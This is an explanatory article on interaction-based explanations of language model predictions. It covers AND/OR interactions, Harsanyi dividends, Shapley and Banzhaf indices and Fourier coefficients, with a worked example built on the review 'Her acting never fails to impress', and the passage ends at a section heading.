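# Decomposing language model predictions into interaction effects among input features

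## What does it mean to split one prediction into interaction effects?

An interaction-based explanation takes one number that a machine-learning model produced for one input and writes it as a sum of effects, each belonging to a word of the input or to a combination of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a running example that shows why combinations matter: "Her acting never fails to impress". A language model that classifies film reviews will normally label this sentence positive. "Never" and "fails" both lean negative, and the sentence is praise only because each reverses the other. An explanation that only scores individual words cannot represent that reversal. In the illustration in *SPEX*, methods of this kind give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, even though both words lean negative on their own.

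### The number to explain

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An explanation covers one of these probabilities at a time, usually that of the token the model goes on to produce. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the unfinished text "he is a green hand in painting means that he is a", where the next word is "beginner". The task is to determine which parts of the text make "beginner" likely, and by how much.

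Shen and colleagues convert the probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as does *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. They suit a method that adds effects together because they have no upper limit. A probability cannot rise above 1, so two words that each raise it from 0.5 to 0.9 cannot both contribute 0.4 when they appear together.

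Other tasks use different numbers. For sentiment, Kang and colleagues use the model's raw score for the class "positive", before any conversion to a probability. When the model writes a whole answer, they use the average log probability it assigns to the tokens of that original answer.

### Keeping some words and masking the rest

To learn what the words contribute, a researcher removes some of them and runs the model again. The researcher must first choose the *input units*, which are the pieces kept or removed as a whole. Kang and colleagues use words for film reviews, sentences for questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, and patches for images. Tokens are another option, but they are awkward for comparing models because two models can split the same word differently. For example, GPT-2 splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while LLaMA-7B treats it as a single token. *A Unified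 Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses words for this reason.

Deleting a word would shift the rest of the sentence, so researchers usually *mask* it by putting something uninformative in its place. Shen and colleagues insert the padding token that a model uses as an empty placeholder. Lou and colleagues replace the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, with a fixed baseline vector. The calculated interaction effects depend on the choice of filler and the choice of output.

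These choices define the function to be explained. If the units are numbered from 1 to n and S is any set of them, the *score function* v(S) is the model's score when the units in S stay in place and all the others are masked. When S contains all six words of the film review, v(S) is the score of the sentence as written. When S contains every word except "never", the input becomes "Her acting [blank] fails to impress", and the score changes from positive to negative.

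Each unit is either kept or masked, so an input with n units has 2ⁿ versions, including the original and the fully masked one. Ten words give 1,024 versions, and twenty give more than a million. Each version has its own score, and the explanation has to account for all of them. This is much harder than matching only the original sentence's score, which any list of word scores with the right total would do, even if the individual scores made no sense.

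### Why scores for single words cannot fit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the simplest kind of candidate. An *additive attribution* consists of a constant φ₀ and one number φᵢ for each unit i, and its estimate for a masked version is the constant plus the numbers of the units still present:

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over all units i in S.

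Two of the best-known explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, have this form. They differ in how they choose the φᵢ.

A small example shows what an additive attribution cannot express. If only "never", "fails" and "impress" count as units, the input has eight masked versions. The table below lists invented scores that a sentiment model might give them. The last column shows the closest an additive attribution can get if it must match the first four rows.

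| Words kept | Score v(S) | Sum of single-word scores |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −1 | −1 |
| impress | +1 | +1 |
| never, fails | 0 | −2 |
| never, impress | −1 | 0 |
| fails, impress | −1 | 0 |
| never, fails, impress | +2 | −1 |

Matching the first row requires a constant of 0, and matching the next three requires word scores of −1, −1 and +1. These scores give the wrong value for each of the other four rows, including the wrong sign for the full sentence, so no additive attribution fits all eight rows.

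The effect of a single word shows the same failure. In an additive attribution, restoring "never" must change the score by the same amount whatever other words are present. In the table, restoring it changes the score by −1 when the sentence is otherwise empty, +1 when "fails" is present, −2 when "impress" is present, and +3 when both are.

An additive method must give each word a single score, which is why negative words can end up with positive scores. SHAP averages the four changes for "never" over every order in which the words could be put back, which gives +0.5. "Fails" also gets +0.5 and "impress" gets +1. These add up to +2, the correct score for the whole sentence, but they give the version with only "never" a score of +0.5 when the model's score is −1. Choosing the constant and the word scores to minimise the squared error over all eight rows still gives "never" and "fails" positive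 scores, at +0.25 each, and the fitted sum reproduces only about 15% of the variance in the model's scores.

### Effects that belong to combinations

An interaction-based explanation gives scores to combinations of units as well as to single units. "Never" and "fails" contribute −1 each on their own, which would add up to −2, but the table gives 0 for the two together. The explanation assigns the +2 difference to the pair. An *interaction effect* is the part of the score that goes to a combination of units rather than to any smaller combination within it. For a larger set, it is the set's score minus everything already assigned to the smaller combinations within it.

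In experiments on real models, these effects have the same units as the score, usually log-odds. For one prompt where the model predicts "variation", Lou and colleagues find that having both "strong" and "spatial" present adds 0.87 to the score. A negative effect means that the combination makes the chosen output less likely.

The *order* of an interaction is the number of units in it. A single word's effect counts as order 1, the pair "never, fails" has order 2, and all three words together have order 3. Additive attribution is the special case that allows nothing above order 1.

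### Origins in field trials and game theory

The arithmetic comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher's analysis of crop trials at the Rothamsted research station in England in the early 1920s. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie contains the first analysis-of-variance table, with entries for the interactions between crop variety and manure. In 1926, Fisher argued against the custom of testing one factor at a time. He thought nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire".

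Fisher's colleague Frank Yates worked out the method in detail. In a trial on peas that Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, reports, the untreated plots yielded 317.3 pounds in total, those with nitrogen 365.1, those with potash 307.5, and those with both 327.1. Nitrogen alone added 47.8 pounds and potash alone took away 9.8, so the two together should have added 38.0. They added 9.8. The shortfall of 28.2 is the same quantity as the +2 for "never" and "fails", with the opposite sign. (Yates halves it by convention, and calls a two-factor interaction "first order" where the count used here gives order 2.)

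*The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937) defines a *factorial experiment* as one that includes all combinations of several sets of treatments. The 2ⁿ masked versions of an n-word sentence are such an experiment, with each word as a treatment that is either applied or withheld. A language model is easier to experiment on than a field, because it gives practically the same score every time it is given the same text, while soil varies from plot to plot. In the pea trial, the interaction was too small to distinguish from the variation between plots.

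Yates also warned that an interaction is a departure from an additive law "provisionally imposed by the statistician", not one present in the data. This applies to language models too, where the presence of an interaction depends partly on the scale. Two words whose effects add perfectly in log-odds will generally show an interaction if the researcher measures probabilities instead.

The same quantity appears in game theory, where it arose from the problem of dividing money fairly. A cooperative game assigns each coalition of players the amount it could earn by itself. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) recounts that John Harsanyi introduced the *dividend* of a coalition in 1959 and developed it in 1963, building on a 1953 result by Lloyd Shapley. A single player's dividend is what that player earns alone. A pair's dividend is what the two earn together minus what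 each earns alone. A larger coalition's dividend is what it earns minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within it. If the players are words and the money is the model's score, the dividends are interaction effects. *shapiq* (2024), a paper on software for computing such quantities, notes that mathematicians know the same construction as the Möbius transform.

Researchers began studying interactions in neural networks in the late 2010s. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, looked for interactions in a network's learned weights, without testing every possible combination. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, studied LSTMs, then the standard networks for text. Their method divides the network's output into the part due to a chosen phrase alone and the part that involves anything outside it. One of their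 test phrases, from a business review site, was "used to be my favorite". Four existing methods rated "favorite" as negative or neutral there, because the sentiment of the whole phrase affected the word's score. The new method rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

That method relied on the internal structure of an LSTM. *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) used the game-theoretic set-up, which needs only the model's outputs. The players are words, and v(S) is the model's output when every word outside S is masked. In 2023, Shen and colleagues applied Harsanyi's dividends to a 1.3-billion-parameter language model.

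### How much a split can tell

If every combination of words gets its own effect, there are as many terms as scores to describe. Three words have seven non-empty combinations, and the constant brings the total to eight terms for eight scores. Ten words need 1,024 terms for 1,024 scores. A list that long describes the model's behaviour but doesn't make it easier to understand.

The approach is useful only if most of the terms are close to zero. A set of interaction effects is *sparse* when a small number of them, out of the 2ⁿ possible, reproduce the scores well. Sparsity is a claim about how trained models behave, since the definition of an interaction does not guarantee it. Lou and colleagues report that a prompt typically yields between 50 and 150 interactions.

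Even a short and accurate list describes only one input. Lundberg and Lee use the term *local* for methods that explain a prediction from a single input. The +2 for "never" and "fails" describes how the invented model responds to one sentence and its masked versions. The model may treat the two words differently in "He never calls and always fails to apologise", where they do not cancel. That sentence has its own score function, so its effects have to be calculated from scratch.

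The result also depends on what the researcher chose to compare the sentence with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that score single units and conclude that all of them make assumptions, since each needs a rule for what the absence of a unit means. Interaction effects also need such a rule because they measure how the score changes between a fully masked input and the real one. A different mask changes the starting point and, in general, the effects.

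## How can a score be divided exactly among all combinations of words?

Once a researcher has chosen the units, the mask and the output, every masked version of the input has a score, and the effects can be calculated from these scores by subtraction. The score of the fully masked input is the constant. The effect of a set of units is the score with only that set unmasked, minus the constant and the effects of all the smaller combinations inside the set.

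Substituting the smaller effects into the larger ones gives a formula that uses only scores:

I(S) = the sum, over all sets T inside S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(T).

Here |S| is the number of units in S, and T runs through every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself. The sum adds the score of S, subtracts the scores of subsets with one unit fewer, adds those with two fewer, and so on. For a pair of words, it is the score with both words, minus the score with each word alone, plus the score with neither.

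I(S) is called the *AND interaction* of S because it contributes to the score only when every unit in S is present. It is the same quantity as the Harsanyi dividend and the Möbius coefficient. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) first subtracts the score of the fully masked input from every other score. This sets the constant to zero and leaves the other effects unchanged.

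The invented sentiment model for "never", "fails" and "impress" has a constant of 0 and seven effects:

| Combination | Score | Score minus smaller effects | AND effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| fails | −1 | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| impress | +1 | 1 − 0 | +1 |
| never, fails | 0 | 0 − (−1 − 1) | +2 |
| never, impress | −1 | −1 − (−1 + 1) | −1 |
| fails, impress | −1 | −1 − (−1 + 1) | −1 |
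| never, fails, impress | +2 | 2 − (−1 − 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 − 1) | +3 |

The seven effects add up to +2, the score of the full sentence. Masking "never" removes the four effects that contain it and leaves −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, the correct score for "fails" and "impress" together. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) reports the same calculation for a real model, a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews. The effects for "Her acting never fails to impress" added up to +0.98, and those without "never" added up to −0.96. The effects containing "never" therefore added up to +1.94.

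The +3 for all three words is the amount by which "impress" changes the interaction between "never" and "fails". That interaction is +2 when "impress" is masked and 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +5 when it is present. In general, an interaction of order 3 measures how much a third word changes the interaction between the other two, and the result is the same whichever word is treated as the third.

### Why the effects always add up

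For any set S of kept units, the effects of all the sets inside S, including the constant, add up to v(S). To prove this, we replace each effect in the sum with its formula and collect all the copies of one score v(L), where L is a set inside S. One copy comes from each set T that contains L and lies within S. Its sign is plus if the number of units in T but not in L is even, and minus if it is odd.

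If L is S itself, there is one copy of v(L), with a plus sign. Otherwise L lacks some unit of S, and the sets T form pairs that differ only in whether they include that unit. The two copies of v(L) from each pair have opposite signs and cancel, so only v(S) remains.

No other list of AND effects reproduces all the scores. If a second list did, both would need the same constant, because only the constant counts when every word is masked. When one word is kept, the only other term is that word's effect, so the lists must agree on every single word. By the same reasoning, they must then agree on every pair, and so on up to the full sentence. Each set of words has a function that equals 1 when the whole set is present and 0 otherwise. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that these functions form a basis, so any score function is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way, with the AND effects as the weights.

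The proof doesn't depend on language or learning. The effects would reproduce the scores exactly whether the scores came from a trained model, a network with random weights, or dice rolled once for each masked version.

This limits what an exact match can show. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, arrange the AND effects in what they call a causal graph, which they consider a faithful explanation of the network's inference because it reproduces the output on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. However, a graph computed from random outputs would reproduce those outputs just as exactly. Their second argument is stronger because it does distinguish the network from random outputs. Usually fewer than 100 effects are enough to approximate the network well, whereas random outputs would generally require nearly all 2ⁿ. Chen, Lou and colleagues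 (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, call the exact match the "universal matching theorem" and acknowledge that it does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

### Sharing the effects among single words

Restoring a word to a partly masked sentence adds every effect that contains the word and otherwise involves only words already present. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives this for any score function. It accounts for the four different changes that "never" produces in the invented model:

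- In an otherwise empty sentence, the change is −1.
- With "fails" present, it is −1 + 2 = +1.
- With "impress" present, it is −1 − 1 = −2.
- With both present, it is −1 + 2 − 1 + 3 = +3.

SHAP's average of these changes over all orders is the word's *Shapley value*. In any given order, the effect of a combination appears when its last member arrives, and that member receives all of it. Each member comes last equally often. On average, then, the members share the effect equally, and a word's Shapley value is the sum of its shares:

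- never: −1 + 2/2 − 1/2 + 3/3 = +0.5
- fails: −1 + 2/2 − 1/2 + 3/3 = +0.5
- impress: +1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 3/3 = +1

These are the SHAP scores found earlier by averaging. The score for "never" is positive because its shares of the combinations add 1.5 to the word's own effect of −1. Neither number can be recovered from the total of 0.5. A model that always added 0.5 for "never", 0.5 for "fails" and 1 for "impress" would have the same three Shapley values, even though it had no interactions and never gave a negative score.

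Ren and colleagues list several properties of the Harsanyi dividend that game theorists consider desirable. The four best known are:

- **Efficiency:** the effects add up to the score of the full input.
- **Linearity:** if one score is the sum of two others, its effects are the sums of theirs.
- **Dummy:** a unit that always changes the score by the same amount has no interactions with other units.
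- **Symmetry:** two units that are interchangeable in every context have the same effects with every other combination.

Linearity is useful for answers longer than one token. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define the score of a whole answer as the sum of its tokens' log-odds, so a combination's effect on the answer is the sum of its effects on the individual tokens.

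These four properties do not single out the Harsanyi dividend. Assigning every word its Shapley value and every combination of words zero also satisfies all four. The AND effects must match the model's score on every masked version of the input, whereas efficiency concerns only the full input.

### Effects that need only one of several words

AND interactions are a clumsy way to describe words that have the same effect. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective makes the review negative. Suppose either adjective alone lowers the score by 3, and adding the other makes no further difference. The AND effects are then −3 for "boring", −3 for "disappointing" and +3 for the pair. The +3 corrects for counting the same drop twice and does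 not mean that the two words together express praise.

The number of corrections grows quickly with the number of words. Suppose the score changes by a fixed amount when at least one of m words is present. Each of the 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty combinations then has an AND effect of that size, with the same sign as the change for odd-sized combinations and the opposite sign for even-sized ones. Five interchangeable words produce 31 equally strong effects and ten produce 1,023, which would make the simple rule behind them hard to recognise.

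An *OR interaction* describes the rule with a single term, because its effect is present when at least one unit in its set is kept. If N is the set of all units, the OR effect of a non-empty set S is

I_OR(S) = −1 × the sum, over all sets T inside S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(N without T).

The score of any masked version is the constant plus the OR effects of all sets that contain at least one kept unit. For the two adjectives, the formula gives −3 for the pair and 0 for each word alone. Li and Zhang prove that no other list of OR effects reproduces every score.

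Chen and colleagues point out that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the kept and masked states swapped. AND effects measure what words add to a blank input, while OR effects measure what is lost as words are masked from the complete input. The OR effect of a single word is the drop in score when that word alone is masked. Representing a rule that requires all of m words takes one AND term but 2ᵐ − 1 OR terms.

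The two starting points can produce very different effects for the same model. In the film review, the AND effect of "never" is −1, because the word is negative by itself. Its OR effect is +3, because masking it in the full sentence lowers the score from +2 to −1. Both numbers are correct, and each belongs to a list that reproduces all eight scores.

### Combining AND and OR interactions

A real sentence may contain both fixed phrases and interchangeable words, so Li and Zhang use both types of interaction at once. They divide the score of every masked version into two parts:

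v_AND(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T) and v_OR(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T).

The AND formula explains the first part and the OR formula explains the second. Each of the 2ⁿ masked versions has its own adjustable number, which Li and Zhang call p and later papers call γ. These numbers cancel when the two parts are added back together, so the explanation is exact whatever values they take.

To pick one, Li and Zhang look for the γ values that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR effects. The Lasso, a statistical method, uses the same penalty because it tends to set many terms to exactly zero. Chen and colleagues justify the penalty by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation.

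They illustrate the procedure with the six-token sentence "A stitch in time saves nine":

1. Make all 64 masked versions by replacing the embeddings of the missing tokens with a baseline embedding.
2. Run the model on each version and record the log-odds of the correct label.
3. Divide each of the 64 scores into an AND part and an OR part, using the current values of γ.
4. Calculate 64 AND effects and 64 OR effects.
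5. Adjust the γ values to reduce the sum of absolute effects, and repeat from step 3 until the sum stops falling.
6. Keep the effects whose absolute value exceeds a threshold.

The three-word film review is small enough to solve exactly. The table compares the result with the lists that use only one type of interaction.

| Combination | AND only | OR only | Combined: AND | Combined: OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
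| never | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| fails | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| impress | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| never, fails | +2 | −5 | +1 | −2 |
| never, impress | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| fails, impress | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| never, fails, impress | +3 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 10 | 20 | 3 | 3 |

The combined list has four terms instead of seven, and its absolute effects add up to 6, the lowest total possible. The terms add 1 if any of the three words is present, subtract 2 if "never" or "fails" is present, add 1 if both of those are present, and add 2 if all three words are present.

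The rules are brief, but few people would describe the sentence this way. "Impress" no longer has an effect of its own, since its +1 comes from a rule that applies equally to "never" and "fails". The interaction between "never" and "fails" was +2 in the AND-only list and is now an AND effect of +1 and an OR effect of −2. The minimisation selects for a small total, which need not match how a person would explain the sentence or how a model calculates its answer.

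Single-word scores cannot show which list is right. The Shapley value also divides the effect of an OR interaction equally among its members, so all three lists give the same scores of +0.5, +0.5 and +1.

### What the researcher can still adjust

Li and Zhang also allow a small error in each score, up to a fixed limit. Language models respond slightly to changes that have no clear meaning, and matching all these fluctuations takes many extra effects, especially of high order, where small errors accumulate. The procedure therefore adds a correction to each score and chooses the corrections together with γ, so the scores are no longer divided exactly.

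The limit is a fraction of the difference between the scores of the full input and the fully masked input. Li and Zhang suggest 5%, Chen and colleagues use 2%, and Zhang and colleagues use 1%. In the film review, where the difference is 2, a 5% limit would let each score move by up to 0.1. A looser limit allows a shorter but less accurate list.

The resulting interactions depend too much on the starting values of γ. For each of two BERT models, Chen and colleagues ran the minimisation twice on the same sentence with different random starting values, then compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type. The two runs shared 10.9% of the AND interactions and 16.2% of the OR interactions for the smaller model, and 17.8% and 20.9% for the larger one.

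This is very little agreement. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues use at most ten units per sentence, so there are at most 1,024 possible sets. Two random selections of 100 from 1,024 would overlap by about 10%, and by more with fewer units. Part of the disagreement may come from weak interactions near the bottom of each list, whose ranks change easily. But in the example they show, the five strongest interactions also changed between runs.

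They attribute the disagreement to local minima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. This is unlikely because each effect is a linear expression in the γ values, and a sum of absolute values of linear expressions is convex, so any local minimum is also a best solution. Either the runs stopped before reaching the minimum, or they reached different lists with the same total. Some ties are unavoidable. For a single word, "all units present" and "at least one unit present" mean the same thing, so an effect of +1 can count as AND, as OR, or as half of each without changing the total.

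Chen and colleagues respond by analysing several models together to find interactions they share. For each combination, they mainly penalise the largest absolute effect found in any model, so once one model has a strong effect, strong effects in the others add little to the penalty. In one comparison of the two BERT models, 25 of the 50 strongest interactions were common to both, up from 16 when the researchers minimised each model's total separately. Some of this increase is expected because the new procedure favours shared interactions. The procedure gives a reason for choosing one exact list over another, but that reason is an additional assumption about what makes a good explanation.

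### The cost of an exact answer

The arithmetic takes little compute compared with running the model. One can go through the words one at a time and, for every set in the table of scores that contains the current word, subtract from its entry the entry for the same set without that word. After the last word, the table contains the AND effects. This avoids applying the formula to each set separately, and Kang and colleagues estimate that it takes about n × 2ⁿ steps for n words.

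Most of the computation goes into the 2ⁿ model runs that produce the scores. Kang and colleagues point out that 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ runs are infeasible for a prompt of 8,000 words, and that nobody could read 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ effects anyway. If the score function can be anything, all 2ⁿ runs are necessary, because the effect of the full set depends on every score.

Shortcuts exist for functions with a known structure. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) studies scores in which each unit multiplies the result by its own factor, with 1 subtracted at the end. The AND effect of a set is then the product of its members' factors after subtracting 1 from each, so n numbers determine all the effects. If twenty words each double the result, all of the more than one million combinations have an effect of exactly 1, so even a very simple function can have no short list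 of AND effects.

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) builds this division into the model itself. Each internal unit of the network responds to a fixed set of inputs and outputs zero if any of them is masked, and the final score is a weighted sum of these units. A single run gives the exact Shapley values. The method works only for networks designed this way, which the researchers built for tables and images, so it cannot be applied to an existing language model.

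For language models, researchers usually keep n small. Chen and colleagues select eight to ten units per input and leave the other words in place. To predict the next word of a Wikipedia passage, they typically give the model the first 30 words and choose ten meaningful ones as units. Analysing LLaMA and the smaller OPT-1.3B together took an average of 47 seconds per passage. The "fully masked" input still contains about 20 unmasked words, and the effects describe only how the ten chosen words interact when those other words are present.

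## How is the strength of an interaction measured, and why do the measures disagree?

In the invented film review, the interaction between "never" and "fails" is +2 with "impress" masked and +5 with "impress" present. The AND effect is +2, because it measures the interaction with all other words masked. A researcher might equally want the +5, or an average of the two. In a ten-word sentence, each pair has 256 interaction values, one for every way of keeping or masking the other eight words. The common measures of interaction strength disagree mainly because they weight these values differently.

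### An average over every mask

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use a measure that gives every masked version the same weight. The *Fourier coefficient* of a set T is

F(T) = 2⁻ⁿ × the sum, over all sets S, of (−1)^(|S∩T|) × v(S).

Here |S∩T| is the number of units of T that S keeps. A score is added to the sum if that number is even and subtracted if it is odd. For "never" and "fails", four of the eight versions keep both words or neither, and their scores average +0.75. The other four keep exactly one, and their scores average −1. The coefficient is half the difference between these averages, or 7/8.

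Fourier analysis usually writes a signal, such as a sound, as a sum of waves. Here it writes the score as a sum of *parity functions*, each multiplied by a coefficient. The parity function of T is +1 when a mask keeps an even number of T's units and −1 when it keeps an odd number. This sum gives the exact score of every masked version, so the Fourier coefficients describe the scores as completely as the AND effects do.

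| Combination | AND effect | Fourier coefficient | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | −1/8 | 1.4% |
| fails | −1 | −1/8 | 1.4% |
| impress | +1 | −3/8 | 12.7% |
| never, fails | +2 | +7/8 | 69.0% |
| never, impress | −1 | +1/8 | 1.4% |
| fails, impress | −1 | +1/8 | 1.4% |
| never, fails, impress | +3 | −3/8 | 12.7% |

"Impress" has a negative coefficient even though it raises the score on average, because keeping one word makes the count odd, which flips the sign. Multiplying a single word's coefficient by −2 gives its average effect on the score, which is +0.75 for "impress".

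The last column follows from the fact that the product of two different parity functions averages zero over all masks. The product is itself a parity function, which is +1 on half of all masks and −1 on the other half. AND effects lack this property. If we square the Fourier expansion of v and average it over all masks, every product of two different terms averages to zero. The average squared score therefore equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, which is known as *Parseval's identity*.

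The coefficient of the empty set is the average score, −1/8 in this example. The squares of the other seven coefficients add up to the variance of the scores, 71/64. The pair "never, fails" contributes 49/64, which is 69% (49/71) of the variance. The three single words together account for 11/71, the same 15% that the best additive attribution reproduced.

Parseval's identity also makes a Fourier list easy to shorten, because the terms' shares of the variance add up. The three terms for the pair, "impress" and the triple together reproduce 94% of the variance. With AND effects, adding a term can make the fit worse. Keeping only the largest effect, the +3 for all three words, reproduces 32% of the variance. Adding the second largest, the +2 for the pair, raises the predicted score of the full review to +5 and fits worse than predicting the average score every time. Refitting the sizes of the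 two terms would fix this, but the refitted numbers would no longer be AND effects.

The two measures also disagree about which combination is strongest. The triple has the largest AND effect but accounts for under 13% of the variance. An AND effect starts from the fully masked input, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over all masks. The +3 applies to only one of the eight versions, so it has little influence on the average. The AND effect of a set of k units equals (−2)ᵏ times the sum of the Fourier coefficients of that set and of every set that contains it. For the triple this is −8 × (−3/8) = +3, and for the pair it is 4 × (7/8 − 3/8) = +2.

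Neither starting point is the full text. A random mask keeps about half the words, almost always between 35 and 65 of them in a 100-word text. Fourier coefficients for long texts therefore mostly describe how a model responds when about half the words are missing. A rule that operates only when the text is nearly complete could strongly affect the prediction on the full text and still have a tiny coefficient.

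### Indices for short explanations

A complete list of either kind contains combinations of every order. Many researchers want a shorter explanation that stops at pairs or triples. An *interaction index* is a rule for producing one. The main indices start from a set's own AND effect and add a weighted share of the AND effects of larger sets. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a family of indices that differ only in their weights.

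The oldest measure is the *Shapley interaction index*. According to *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019), the game theorist G. Owen proposed it for pairs in 1972, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger sets in 1999. It averages a set's interaction over all contexts of the same size, then averages the results across sizes. A context that keeps t other units has weight t!(n − t − k)!/(n − k + 1)!, where n is the total number of units and k is the order of the interaction. "Never" and "fails" have one context of size 0 and one of size 1, with interactions of 2 and 5, so their index is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5.

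This index measures how much the presence of one word changes the Shapley value of another. If "fails" is always present, "never" changes the score by +1 without "impress" and by +3 with it, so its Shapley value is +2. If "fails" is always masked, the changes are −1 and −2, so its Shapley value is −1.5. The difference between the two Shapley values is again 3.5. Grabisch and Roubens called this relation the *recursive axiom*. *Faith-Shap* reports their proof that this is the only index that satisfies the recursive axiom, linearity, symmetry and the dummy property and gives single units their Shapley values.

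The *Banzhaf interaction index* is the plain average over all contexts, each with weight 1/2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. It satisfies the same axioms, except that single units receive their *Banzhaf values*, the average of their effects over all contexts. The Banzhaf value of "never" is +0.25. The index also satisfies *2-efficiency*, which means that if a researcher fuses two words into one unit, the new unit's value is the sum of the two old values. The Banzhaf interaction of a set of k units is (−2)ᵏ times its Fourier coefficient, so for "never" and "fails" it is 4 × 7/8 = 3.5.

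Neither index has the efficiency property, so its values need not add up to the score of the full input. The Shapley values of the three words already add up to the review's score of +2, and adding the Shapley interactions of the pairs and the triple brings the total to 9.5. The pair scores therefore give information about the word scores but are not further parts of the total.

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the *Shapley–Taylor index* to restore efficiency. The researcher first chooses a maximum order, ℓ. Each set below that order receives its plain AND effect. Each set of exactly order ℓ also receives an equal share of the AND effect of every larger set that contains it. For pairs, this is the same as putting the words back in random order, measuring each pair's interaction in the presence of the words that came before both, and taking the average over all orders. "Impress" comes before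 both "never" and "fails" in a third of the orders, so the index for that pair is ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 5 = 3.

The extra axiom is *interaction distribution*. If a score depends only on whether all the members of one set are present, no smaller set below the maximum order may receive credit. The Shapley–Taylor index is the only one that satisfies this axiom along with linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. It is named for its parallel with the Taylor series in calculus, where the low-order terms come from derivatives at a starting point and a remainder covers everything else.

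*Faith-Shap* defines its index as the set of effects up to order ℓ whose sums best predict the model's scores over all masked versions of the input. These effects minimize the weighted squared error while matching the scores of the fully masked and full inputs exactly. For the other versions, the weight of one that keeps s of n words is proportional to 1/(C(n, s) × s × (n − s)), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With ten words, a version that keeps one word gets 70 times the weight of a version that keeps five.

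The paper proves that this is the only index of the best-fit kind to satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency together. For a set S of k units, the solution is I(S) plus a correction:

(−1)^(ℓ−k) × k/(ℓ+k) × C(ℓ, k) × the sum, over all sets T that contain S and have more than ℓ units, of I(T) × C(|T|−1, ℓ)/C(|T|+ℓ−1, ℓ+k).

For "never" and "fails" at ℓ = 2, the correction is half of the triple's +3, which gives 3.5. The weights depend only on the sizes of S and T. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses that fact to calculate the index for 20 features in under ten seconds from a table of more than a million scores.

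The table compares the measures for two pairs in the review. The last two rows use a maximum order of 2. All sums run over S and every larger set T that contains S.

| Measure | Distinguishing condition | Calculation from AND effects | never, fails | never, impress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effect | matches every masked version | I(S) | +2 | −1 |
| Shapley interaction | recursive, with Shapley values for single units | sum of I(T)/(\|T\|−k+1) | +3.5 | +0.5 |
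| Banzhaf interaction | recursive, with Banzhaf values for single units | sum of I(T)/2^(\|T\|−k) | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | efficiency and interaction distribution | I(S) below order ℓ; sum of I(T)/C(\|T\|, ℓ) at order ℓ | +3 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | efficiency and best weighted fit | I(S) plus the correction above | +3.5 | +0.5 |

Three of the measures agree on these pairs only because the example has three words. A four-word AND effect would add 1/3 of its size to the score of each pair inside it under Shapley, 1/4 under Banzhaf, 1/6 under Shapley–Taylor and 3/10 under Faith-Shap. For a ten-word effect, the share is 1/9 under Shapley and 1/256 under Banzhaf.

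Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the measure. The interaction between "never" and "impress" is −1 when "fails" is masked and +2 when it is present. The AND effect uses only the first value, so the two words appear to work against each other. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the first value twice the weight of the second, so they appear not to interact. The other indices weight the two values equally, so the words appear to reinforce each other. All three results are valid, but a reader who sees only one would not know that the relationship reverses when "fails" is present.

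### Arguments over the right index

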